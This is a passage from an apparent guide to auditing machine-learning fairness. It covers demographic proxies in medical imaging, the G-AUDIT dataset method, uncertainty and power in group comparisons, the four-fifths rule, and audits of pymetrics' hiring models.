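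Training a model to predict the attribute can catch both patterns. Researchers usually report the model's accuracy as the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that it scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A low AUC is reassuring only if the model was flexible enough. In the city example, an ordinary logistic regression on the two features would do no better than chance, because it adds the features' separate effects and ignores their combinations.

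### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Networks trained on one hospital's chest X-rays also did well on those from other hospitals. Radiologists had generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and that most imaging tasks had nothing to do with race.

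The researchers then looked for an explanation in the patients' recorded characteristics. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. A tester who checked only these columns would have concluded that the data contained little information about race.

Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the signal for race to any one part of the X-ray. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. Neural networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Cropping or blurring X-rays therefore seems unlikely to remove the signal.

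Race is harder to predict from some kinds of medical image than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well to other institutions. The networks seemed to predict race through other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

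Gichoya and colleagues showed that a network can learn to recognise race, and relied on earlier studies for evidence that diagnostic models perform differently across racial groups. Neither finding shows that recognising race causes the difference in performance, so their experiments do not establish their claim that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes by race.

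### Testing whether the model uses the information

Recovering an attribute from the data does not prove that a model uses it. Suppose another lender has the same 2,000 applicants, but its model approves anyone who repaid their last loan and does not use the district. A predictor can still guess each applicant's group from the district with 80% accuracy. To tell the two lenders' models apart, the tester can switch the district in every file, leave everything else unchanged and run both models again. The model that relies on the district reverses all 2,000 decisions, and the other reverses none.

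When many features together indicate an applicant's group, changing them one at a time can miss their combined effect. The tester can instead compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and repayment histories whose other features suggest different groups. If the model approves applicants who appear to belong to group A more often than the others, its decisions depend on information that also indicates group membership.

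Researchers can't switch the race in an X-ray this way, so they examine the network itself. A neural network turns an image into a list of internal features, and its last layer uses them to produce a diagnosis. In a common test, researchers replace the last layer with one that predicts race and train only the new layer. If it succeeds, the features contain information about race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed how little a positive result proves. They applied the test to four networks:

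| How the network was trained | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| To detect disease, on patients of all three races | 0.78–0.80 |
| To detect disease, on White patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
| On everyday photographs, with no medical images | 0.77–0.79 |
| Not at all (random settings) | 0.67–0.75 |

The network trained on everyday photographs cannot have learned to use race for diagnosis, but it scored about as well as the disease detectors. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the attribute.

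A more direct approach is to change how much information about the attribute a model encodes and see whether its unfairness changes too. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) gave a diagnostic network a second task, predicting the patient's age or race. They could strengthen this task to make the network's internal features encode more of that information, or reverse it to make them encode less. They trained 125 versions for each test and checked whether the versions that encoded more also had larger gaps in error rates.

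For an enlarged heart, versions of the model that held more information about race tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.47), which suggests that the model was using race as a shortcut. For acne, the model held a lot of information about age and missed the condition more often in older people, and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. But changing how much age information the model held made no significant difference to the gap, so the gap probably had another cause.

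Brown and colleagues also compared models that detect fluid around the lungs. They trained some on data in which patients with and without the condition were of similar age, and others on data in which the two groups' average ages differed by 11 years. Among models from which age was equally easy to recover, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of life for those trained on similar ages and by 47% for those trained on differing ages. The recoverability of age is therefore a poor indicator of how unfairly a model treats age groups. The method requires retraining the model many times, which an outside tester usually cannot do.

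### Conflicting evidence on use

Later studies disagree on how much diagnostic models rely on demographic information. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital. Models whose internal features made an attribute easier to predict tended to have larger gaps in error rates, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases they highlight. They conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts.

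Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, got a different result using images from the same hospital. They froze six existing networks and trained a simple classifier on their internal features to find signs of disease. They then subtracted the part of those features that a linear formula could predict from a given attribute, and retrained the classifier.

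| Attribute removed | AUC for recovering the attribute before removal | Drop in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex and race were easier to recover than heart failure, but removing them hardly affected the diagnoses. Removing race also barely narrowed the gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070.

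These results do not rule out that other models use race. Kim and colleagues removed only the linear part of the signal, and a small neural network could still recover race from the rest with an AUC of 0.91. Their simple classifier could not use what remained, but a fully trained network like those of Yang and colleagues might. The two studies also measured different gaps. Together with the acne and heart results, they suggest that whether a model uses such information depends on the disease, the data and how the developer trained the model, so a tester has to check each model.

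No single check is reliable enough to establish whether a dataset contains stand-ins for race, sex or age. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, compared 12 methods on artificial data. Three of them flagged shortcuts in data that had none, but seven or more methods never made this mistake at the same time.

### How G-AUDIT ranks risks before training

In the study by Kim and colleagues, a model's dependence on an attribute was related more to how strongly the attribute was associated with the disease in the data than to how easy it was to recover. A developer can measure both before training any diagnostic model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration used this idea to develop G-AUDIT, a method for auditing medical datasets. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital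 Medicine* in 2026) describes the method. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version for images that could find nearly invisible marks planted in them.

For each recorded attribute, such as age or type of camera, the tester first calculates its *utility*, which measures how much knowing the attribute helps in guessing the outcome label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y ∣ A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y ∣ A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. Suppose two clinics each supply the same number of skin photographs, and cancer appears in 80% of one clinic's photographs and 20% of the other's. Half of all the photographs then show cancer, so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. Knowing the clinic reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the clinic's utility is 0.28. The actual calculation also corrects for matches that would arise by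 chance.

The tester then measures *detectability*, or how well a model can recover the attribute from the image, text or table. The tester divides the data into several parts and predicts the attribute in each part using a model trained on all the others. Detectability is the amount of information these predictions provide about the true values.

A predictor may infer a patient's race, sex or age by recognising the disease. If most cancer patients in the data are old, a network that recognises cancer can predict age without any other sign of it. When the disease affects the data, as it can affect what a photograph shows, the tester therefore trains separate predictors for patients with and without it. When the label instead depends on the data, as when an annotator judges a sentence, separating the records by label could create false associations, so the tester uses all the records together.

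Finally, the tester plots the two scores against each other. Attributes that score high on both pose the greatest risk, because a model can detect them and gain accuracy by using them. G-AUDIT has no fixed threshold for risk, and an expert has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a flaw in the data or a real sign of disease.

To estimate the possible damage, the tester can add an easily visible mark to the training images, vary how strongly it correlates with the label, and train a model at each level. The tester then runs each model on images in which the correlation is reversed. The drop in AUC is an approximate upper limit on the harm a real attribute with the same utility could do.

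### What G-AUDIT found

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to images, text and tables. The images were from ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 photographs for detecting skin cancer.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
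| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest attributes were properties of the photograph rather than the patient. Image size probably indicates the camera or the clinic, and the predictor could recover it even after every picture had been resized to the same dimensions. For a planted mark with similar utility, AUC fell by about 0.2 in the worst case. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but carried no information about the label, so it is an unlikely shortcut in this dataset. This does not show that a model would diagnose all skin colours equally well.

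The text consisted of 5,201 passages from doctors' notes, which annotators had labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of three tasks, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relies on the specialty may still treat demographic groups differently without recognising race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

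The table held 34,386 records of intensive-care patients, with 40 features for predicting death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature, which may reflect a hospital's habits as much as a patient's health. Some attributes had enough utility to lower AUC by up to 0.2 in the worst case.

Such shortcuts also affect the audit set. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin photographs from two clinics, one of which treated high-risk patients and regularly placed a ruler beside the lesion. Suppose a ruler appears in 90 of 100 photographs of cancer and 10 of 100 others. A model that only detects rulers would have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It would score well on an audit set from the same clinics but miss every cancer in smartphone pictures without rulers.

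### What G-AUDIT needs

The tester has to supply the data, the outcome labels and a column for each attribute they want to examine. Drenkow and colleagues say that the method would automatically find shortcuts that researchers had previously spotted by eye, such as watermarks on X-rays. It can do this only if someone has recorded which X-rays have watermarks. Race also has to be recorded, and only two of the six chest X-ray datasets used by Yang and colleagues include it. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image datasets include self-reported race where possible.

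The method can also miss recorded attributes. In the skin analysis, the researchers left out images with any missing attribute, and in the hospital table they merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 patients, such as Guatemalan and Honduran. Because utility measures one attribute at a time, it would miss two attributes that predict the label only in combination, unless the tester adds a column that combines them.

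### Whether to remove proxies

Removing demographic information can make a model fairer without much loss of performance. In the heart example, Brown and colleagues found versions of the model that were fairer than the original and equally accurate. Yang and colleagues found that training methods that suppress such information could close gaps in error rates with little loss of AUC. On data from other hospitals, the models from which demographic attributes were hardest to recover had the smallest gaps on average. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images makes race harder to detect and improves fairness.

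A proxy may also be a legitimate predictor. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that doesn't account for these differences may miss more disease. Yang and colleagues found that closing the gap in error rates could worsen calibration between groups. When Kim and colleagues removed information about two heart conditions correlated with race, the racial gap in AUC grew from 0.071 to 0.079, because the classifier lost useful evidence and its performance fell more for some groups than for others.

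One useful test for a lender is whether the feature predicts repayment within each group. The table shows two possibilities for the districts in the first example.

| Share who would repay | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *District matters only through group* | | |
| Group A | 80% | 80% |
| Group B | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone | 76% | 64% |
| *District matters in itself* | | |
| Group A | 80% | 60% |
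| Group B | 80% | 60% |
| Everyone | 80% | 60% |

In both cases, the district seems to predict repayment when the lender looks at all applicants together. In the first, it does so only because more members of group A live in district 1, so using the district means judging applicants by their group. In the second, removing the district would discard real information about risk. Even then, refusing everyone in district 2 turns away the 60% who would repay, and the lender could probably judge applicants better by their own payment records.

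## Measuring differences between groups and their uncertainty

After checking the people, records, outcomes and proxies, the tester can quickly calculate the gap between groups. The audit set is only a sample, and another sample from the same population would give slightly different rates. Part of any measured gap therefore comes from chance, and when a group is small, chance can account for all of it.

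### From decisions to a gap in six steps

The loan model in the first example approves 450 of 500 creditworthy applicants in group A and 96 of 120 in group B. A tester would analyse this as follows:

1. Choose the metric and the threshold before looking at any results. Here the metric is the true positive rate, at the threshold the lender actually uses.
2. Calculate the metric for each group: 90% and 80%.
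3. Compare the rates as a difference (10 points) or a ratio (0.89).
4. Attach an interval to the comparison: the difference is probably between 2 and 18 points.
5. If the audit compares many groups or metrics, correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Report how many people each rate is based on. For these rates that is 500 and 120, not the 1,000 and 400 applicants in the audit set.

The choice of metric can decide whether a test finds a difference between groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, and try it on chest X-rays. At a single threshold, their network wrongly cleared ill patients significantly more often in some racial groups than in others. The AUC, which summarises performance over all thresholds, did not differ significantly. The curves behind the AUC were similar for White and Black patients, but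 the shared threshold fell at a different point on each. Reporting only the AUC would have missed a difference that affects patients.

The third step also matters more than it seems to. If a model approves 80% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio between approval rates is 0.89, which sounds mild, but the ratio between refusal rates is 2. The difference is 10 points in both cases. Yet a difference of one point is serious if one group's rate is 2% and the other's is 1%. Publishing both groups' rates lets readers calculate either the difference or the ratio.

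For the fourth step, the tester needs the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a rate p based on n people, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 1.3 points for group A and 3.7 for group B. The standard error of the difference is √(1.3² + 3.7²) = 3.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 7.6, so the *95% confidence interval* is 10 ± 7.6 points. If testers drew many samples and calculated such an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from group B, so doubling the number of creditworthy applicants in group A would narrow the interval only from ±7.6 to ±7.4 points.

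### How many positives a test needs

A true positive rate depends only on people with the favourable outcome label, the group's *positives*. If one in ten people in a group of 500 has that label, the group has 50 positives. If the model selects 40 of them, the rate is 80%, plus or minus 11 points. The tester needs four times as many positives to halve that margin.

Finding a gap takes more people than most audit sets contain. The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. For a power of 80%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

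n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

positives. To detect a difference between 80% and 85%, that is 7.85 × 0.2875/0.0025, or about 900 in each group. If 30% of applicants are creditworthy, the tester has to collect 3,000 applicants per group. With only 100 positives in each group, the test would miss this gap about 85% of the time.

Dividing a dataset into intersectional groups quickly leaves few examples in each. The table shows this for 10,000 applicants, 30% of whom are creditworthy, divided evenly among the groups. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a true positive rate of 80%.

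| Attributes combined | Groups | Applicants per group | Positives per group | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 | 3,000 | ±1.4 points |
| Sex (2) | 2 | 5,000 | 1,500 | ±2 points |
| Sex, race (5) | 10 | 1,000 | 300 | ±5 points |
| Sex, race, age band (4) | 40 | 250 | 75 | ±9 points |
| Sex, race, age band, disability (2) | 80 | 125 | 37 or 38 | ±13 points |

Real groups differ in size, so estimates for the smallest ones are much less certain. Suppose half the applicants are women, 5% belong to a particular racial group, 20% are over 60 and 10% are disabled. If these attributes are unrelated, about five of every 10,000 applicants are disabled women over 60 from that racial group, and one or two of those five are creditworthy.

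### Intervals for small groups

The simple interval is unreliable when a group has few positives. Suppose the lender's audit set also includes a group C with 12 creditworthy applicants, of whom the model approves 10. The formula above gives a rate of 83% with an interval from 62% to 104%. If the model had approved 10 out of 10, the formula would give a margin of zero, even though ten applicants are too few to determine the rate exactly.

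The *Wilson interval* avoids both absurdities. It contains every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising, and uses the standard error that each of those rates would imply:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)]/(1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 10 out of 12, it runs from 55% to 95%, and for 10 out of 10, from 72% to 100%.

*Newcombe's interval* combines two Wilson intervals into one for the difference d between two rates. If l and u are the lower and upper Wilson limits for each group, the difference lies between

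d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²) and d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The measured gap between groups A and C is 7 points, but its uncertainty interval runs from −6 to 35, so group C could be slightly better off than group A or far worse off.

For metrics without such a formula, a tester can use the *bootstrap*. The computer draws a new sample of the same size from the audit set, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the metric. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. The bootstrap cannot create variety that the data lack, so if the model approved all ten positives in a group, every new sample with positives from that group will have a true positive rate of 100%. Some small samples may contain no positives, which leaves the true positive rate undefined. The meval toolbox therefore draws positives and negatives separately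 when a metric needs both and there are few cases.

All these methods assume that the tester drew people independently from the population of interest. If an image dataset has several photographs of each person, the tester should resample people instead of photographs, because ten photographs of one person provide less information than photographs of ten people. None of the intervals accounts for wrong labels or people missing from the dataset, so an estimate can be wrong even when its interval is narrow.

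### Why a non-significant gap does not show equality

A difference is *statistically significant* at the 5% level if a gap at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time when the groups' true rates are equal. The gap for group C is not significant, so an audit report might state that it "found no significant difference" for that group. This is true but easy to misread, because the same data are compatible with a disadvantage of 35 points. Any model can produce this result if the group is small enough.

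To claim that two groups fare about equally, a tester needs an *equivalence test*. An ordinary test assumes that the rates are equal and asks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test makes the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as some margin, and requires the data to rule that out. With a margin of five points, the two hypotheses are:

- to be rejected: the true gap is 5 points or more, in either direction
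- to be shown: the true gap is less than 5 points

The tester tests each end of the margin at the 5% level, which amounts to checking whether a 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. These are the results for the loan model, using Newcombe's method:

| Comparison | Measured gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, A and B | 0 points | −4 to 4 | Equivalent within 5 points |
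| True positive rate, A and B | 10 points | 4 to 17 | Different |
| True positive rate, A and C | 7 points | −5 to 30 | Undecided |

The test does not determine the margin, so someone has to decide how large a difference is tolerable, and should do so before seeing the results. For a lender with 10,000 creditworthy applicants a year from one group, each five-point gap means wrongly refusing 500 more of them. Narrow margins also need a lot of data. If both true rates are 80%, showing equivalence within five points with 80% power takes about 1,100 positives per group.

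### Testing many groups at once

A tester who compares 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when no real differences exist and the comparisons are independent. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. (A *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the true rates are equal.)

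The *Holm–Bonferroni correction*, which meval uses, gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction but can detect more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.400. Without correction, four are significant. The Bonferroni limit is 0.01 for every test, so only the first result passes. Holm's second limit is 0.0125, so the second result also passes. The third is above its limit of 0.0167, so the procedure stops there.

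Correcting for multiple tests makes real gaps harder to find. With the Bonferroni limit for 20 groups, detecting a difference between 80% and 85% takes about 1,700 positives per group instead of 900. Running fewer tests therefore helps. Comparing each of 80 groups with every other takes 3,160 tests, while comparing each with a single reference group takes 80 at most. Choosing which groups to test after seeing the results does not reduce the correction needed, because the tester has in effect already tested all of them.

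Sutariya and Petersen compare each group with people who differ on every attribute that defines it. For example, they would compare women under 25 with people who are 25 or older and not women. This keeps the number of tests low but leaves out older women and younger men, so a model that fails only young women and one that is worse for all women could produce the same result. The intersectional comparisons in the cleaning study by Guha and colleagues also leave out people who share only some of a group's attributes. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox also lets the tester set a minimum group size, which avoids very unreliable estimates but leaves the audit with no findings about the smallest groups.

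Some metrics are unsuitable for comparing groups even with the right corrections. As the balanced test set showed, precision depends on a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who are positives. Measures built on precision, such as the F1 score, also depend on it. In Sutariya and Petersen's other test, on photographs of skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently mostly because their base rates differed. They found no significant difference in AUC, which does not depend on the base rate.

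The usual measure of calibration error depends on group size. If a perfectly calibrated model gives everyone a score of 0.5, the observed share of positives will typically be about one percentage point from 50% among 1,000 people, but about 12 points away among 10 people. The small group's calibration looks about ten times worse, although the model is equally well calibrated for both. The toolbox includes a version of the measure that corrects for this.

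### Borrowing information from other groups

The best remedy for a small group is to collect more data, for example through the oversampling described earlier. When that is impossible, a tester can use a *partial pooling* model, which assumes that the groups' true rates are scattered around a common average and moves each group's measured rate towards that average. The fewer positives a group has, the further its rate moves.

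Suppose the average true positive rate is 88%, and the spread between groups suggests giving that average the weight of 40 people. Group C's estimate is then (10 + 0.88 × 40)/(12 + 40) = 87%, up from 83%. Group A has 500 positives, so its estimate stays at 90%. Across many small groups, these estimates are usually closer to the truth than the raw rates, and they produce fewer false alarms.

However, pooled estimates rest on an assumption close to what the audit is meant to test. If the model approved only 70% of creditworthy people in group C, a true gap of 20 points, the pooled estimate from 12 people would show a gap of about six points on average. The tester must also choose or estimate the pooling weight, and three groups provide little evidence of how much groups vary. A tester who uses pooling should report the raw rates beside the pooled ones.

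### Using people without outcome labels

Often a tester has many records but few outcome labels. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, propose a method for this situation called Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation (SSME). It needs the scores of several models for the same task, and works in three stages:

1. It estimates how the scores are distributed among people with each outcome. To include unlabelled people, it starts with a guess at their outcomes, estimates the distributions, uses these to improve the guesses, and repeats.
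2. It calculates from each unlabelled person's scores how likely each outcome is, and draws an outcome at random with those probabilities.
3. It calculates the metric using both the real and the drawn outcomes, and averages the result over many draws.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on hospital records from the Boston area, with models that predict critical outcomes. They used 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, and checked the estimates for each demographic group against a large set of held-out labels. SSME reduced the error in these estimates 5.3-fold for groups defined by sex, 2.6-fold for race and 2.4-fold for age, compared with using the labelled cases alone.

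These improvements are relative to a very weak baseline, since 20 cases divided by race leave only a few in each group. Another method that uses unlabelled data did almost as well for race and age, though not for sex. Across all tasks in the main experiments, SSME's reduction in error also shrank as labels were added, from 5.6-fold with 20 labels to 3-fold with 50 and 1.6-fold with 100.

SSME assumes that the labelled and unlabelled people come from the same population. This is true if the tester labelled a random sample, but not if a lender knows the outcomes only of people it approved. The method also learns one relationship between scores and outcomes from everyone and applies it to each group. Suppose 900 people from group A and 100 from group B all have the same scores, and 60% of group A but 80% of group B have the outcome. The method would assign everyone a probability of about 62%,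 hiding the 20-point difference in calibration. Its good results on the hospital data suggest that the groups there did not differ so strongly. A tester needs labels from each group to check for such differences, which limits how much labelling the method can avoid.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known cut-off for comparing groups, the *four-fifths rule*, does not account for uncertainty. Four US federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher one generally does not. The loan model's ratio of 0.62 is below this cut-off.

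A significance test can reach the opposite verdict:

| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Fails | 0.9 |
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | Fails | 1.6 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | Passes | 7.1 |

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about two standard errors. The first case is very weak evidence, because if the employer picked eight of the 20 applicants by lottery, the split would be at least this uneven about 65% of the time. The third case is very unlikely to be due to chance, and 500 fewer people from group B got through.

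The EEOC's text allows for both problems. Smaller differences may count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and larger ones may not if they rest on small numbers, in which case the text suggests looking at a longer period or at the same procedure elsewhere. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) points out that the rule was only ever a rule of thumb for enforcement. US courts treat a ratio below four-fifths as neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and generally rely on significance tests.

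Ratios also make selective employers look worse. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 2% of White and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the rule and the second passes, although its gap is 17 points instead of half a point. Significance tests have a different weakness, because in a large enough dataset even a trivial difference becomes significant. A tester should therefore report the size of the gap together with its interval. (An employer can also pass the rule overall and fail it for individual positions.)

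The rule's legal future is uncertain. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues mainly that they create liability without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not change the employment statute or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive part of the Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect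 in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply their own versions.

### When developers build models to pass the test

Courts apply these tests to decisions an employer has already made about real applicants, but developers of hiring software also use them while building a model. Raghavan and Kim describe firms that compare selection rates on a test set, remove the features that contribute to any significant difference, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. They worry that such firms will reduce their legal risk without finding out why the disparity arose.

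A developer can make a model pass the four-fifths rule by curating the test set. The loan model approves 124 of 400 people in group B, or 31%. If the developer adds 90 creditworthy people from group B, and the model approves 80% of them as before, the total becomes 196 of 490, or 40%. This is exactly four-fifths of group A's 50%, so the unchanged model now passes. A developer can also pass a significance test by using less data. With a quarter of the applicants and the same rates, the gap in true positive rates would be 10 ± 15 points, a range that includes zero.

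A model can also pass a test of equal selection rates because of the threshold at which the rates are measured. Suppose each group has 100 applicants and the software lets through 80 from each, but 40 of the 50 highest scorers come from group A. If the recruiter interviews people in order of score and stops after 50, group A gets four times as many interviews as group B, even though the model passed the test.

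Even without manipulation, a test result applies only to the data used in the test. A model that selects groups at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. A regulator could try to prevent manipulation by keeping its own test set, but Raghavan and Kim doubt that this would work for hiring software, because one product needs recorded interviews and another needs answers to its own questionnaire.

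They want to keep comparisons of selection rates because these do not rely on outcome labels and can push firms to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to much the same pressure because it considers changes made to alter the racial balance to be discrimination in themselves.

A model can select people from each group at equal rates without predicting anything. Raghavan and Kim therefore want pre-deployment audits to also report the model's accuracy at the threshold the employer will use, its accuracy for each group, and whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in every group. They also want firms to disclose how they chose the candidates, thresholds and metrics, and they think passing an audit should not protect firms from later claims.

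## Choosing the level of detail at which to compare groups

Dividing an audit set into smaller groups makes each estimate less certain, so testers often pool their data. But pooling can hide discrimination or create the appearance of it where there is none. Testers have to decide how finely to divide both the decisions, for example by job or branch, and the people.

### When opposite gaps cancel out

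Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a hiring tool that often recommends a group for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for each kind of job:

| Selected | Group A | Group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Finance | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 0.67 |
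| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs, but the pooled selection rates are equal. Applicants from group B are still at a disadvantage when they apply for the finance job.

Pooling can also produce a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose another tool selects 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, whatever their group. Each group has 1,000 applicants. In group A, 800 apply for warehouse jobs and 200 for finance jobs, while in group B, 200 apply for warehouse jobs and 800 for finance jobs. The tool then selects 520 people from group A and 280 from group B, so group B's overall selection rate is 0.54 times group A's. The gap arises because more of group B applied for the job that is harder to get.

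A tester could try to avoid this by calculating the gap within each job and averaging the results. This correctly gives zero for the second tool, but it also gives zero for the first, because the 20-point gaps in opposite directions cancel. The tester therefore has to look at each job separately, as well as at any average.

### How pymetrics tested its models before release

The hiring company pymetrics shows how much this choice can matter. Its software screens applicants through online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to recognise applicants who play like the client's successful employees.

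Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company built these models in 2020. It used three datasets:

- The *in group* was usually 50 to 100 high-performing employees in the role.
- The *out group* was a sample of earlier players, chosen to resemble the likely applicants.
- The *bias group* was usually more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their sex and race, with equal numbers from each demographic group.

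Pymetrics trained the model on the first two datasets and audited it on the bias group. It first dropped players who had missed more than two of the 12 games, capped extreme values and filled in the remaining missing values with the median.

A data scientist then searched for a set of features that predicted well with little disparity. The final model had to satisfy the four-fifths rule on the bias group both when it selected the top half of the scores and when it selected the top 30%. If no model passed, pymetrics could work with the client to choose the example employees differently, or abandon the model. Raghavan and Kim worry about this kind of repeated testing and rebuilding.

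### What the 2021 audit examined

The Northeastern University researchers who carried out the audit had access to source code, internal documents and one client's complete data. They published the results jointly with pymetrics employees. The company paid for the work through a grant, which the university received before delivering its findings.

Wilson and colleagues found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial categories, and that the models did not use demographic data as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the in group, but failed. The software did not prevent a data scientist from releasing an untested model, but a second data scientist had to review each model and a checklist of more than 100 questions.

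The auditors also checked whether the data cleaning had affected the result. The patterns of missing values differed significantly between several demographic groups, so filling every gap with the same median could have distorted the test. The model still passed when the auditors filled the gaps in other ways.

By agreement, the audit did not evaluate the four-fifths rule or test intersectional groups. It also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or review the annual checks that pymetrics said it ran on deployed models using real applicants.

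The auditors could not directly check whether the bias group resembled future applicants. The group contained only people who had applied to earlier clients and answered an optional demographic survey. In the company's own data, answering the survey did not appear to depend much on demographics, and players came from 191 countries and many occupations. This variety does not show that the bias group matched the applicants for any particular job.

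The audit confirmed that pymetrics carried out the test it had described, but the audit did not measure how the models treated the people who later applied.

### Results for each position

Five years later, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined what happened to those people. They obtained pymetrics records of about 4.2 million applications, made by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could not veto their findings.

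They counted a position as having *adverse impact* on a group if the group's selection rate there failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. An applicant counted as selected if the software recommended them. The table uses their main results, which correct for the number of positions tested.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
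| Ratio to the highest pooled rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
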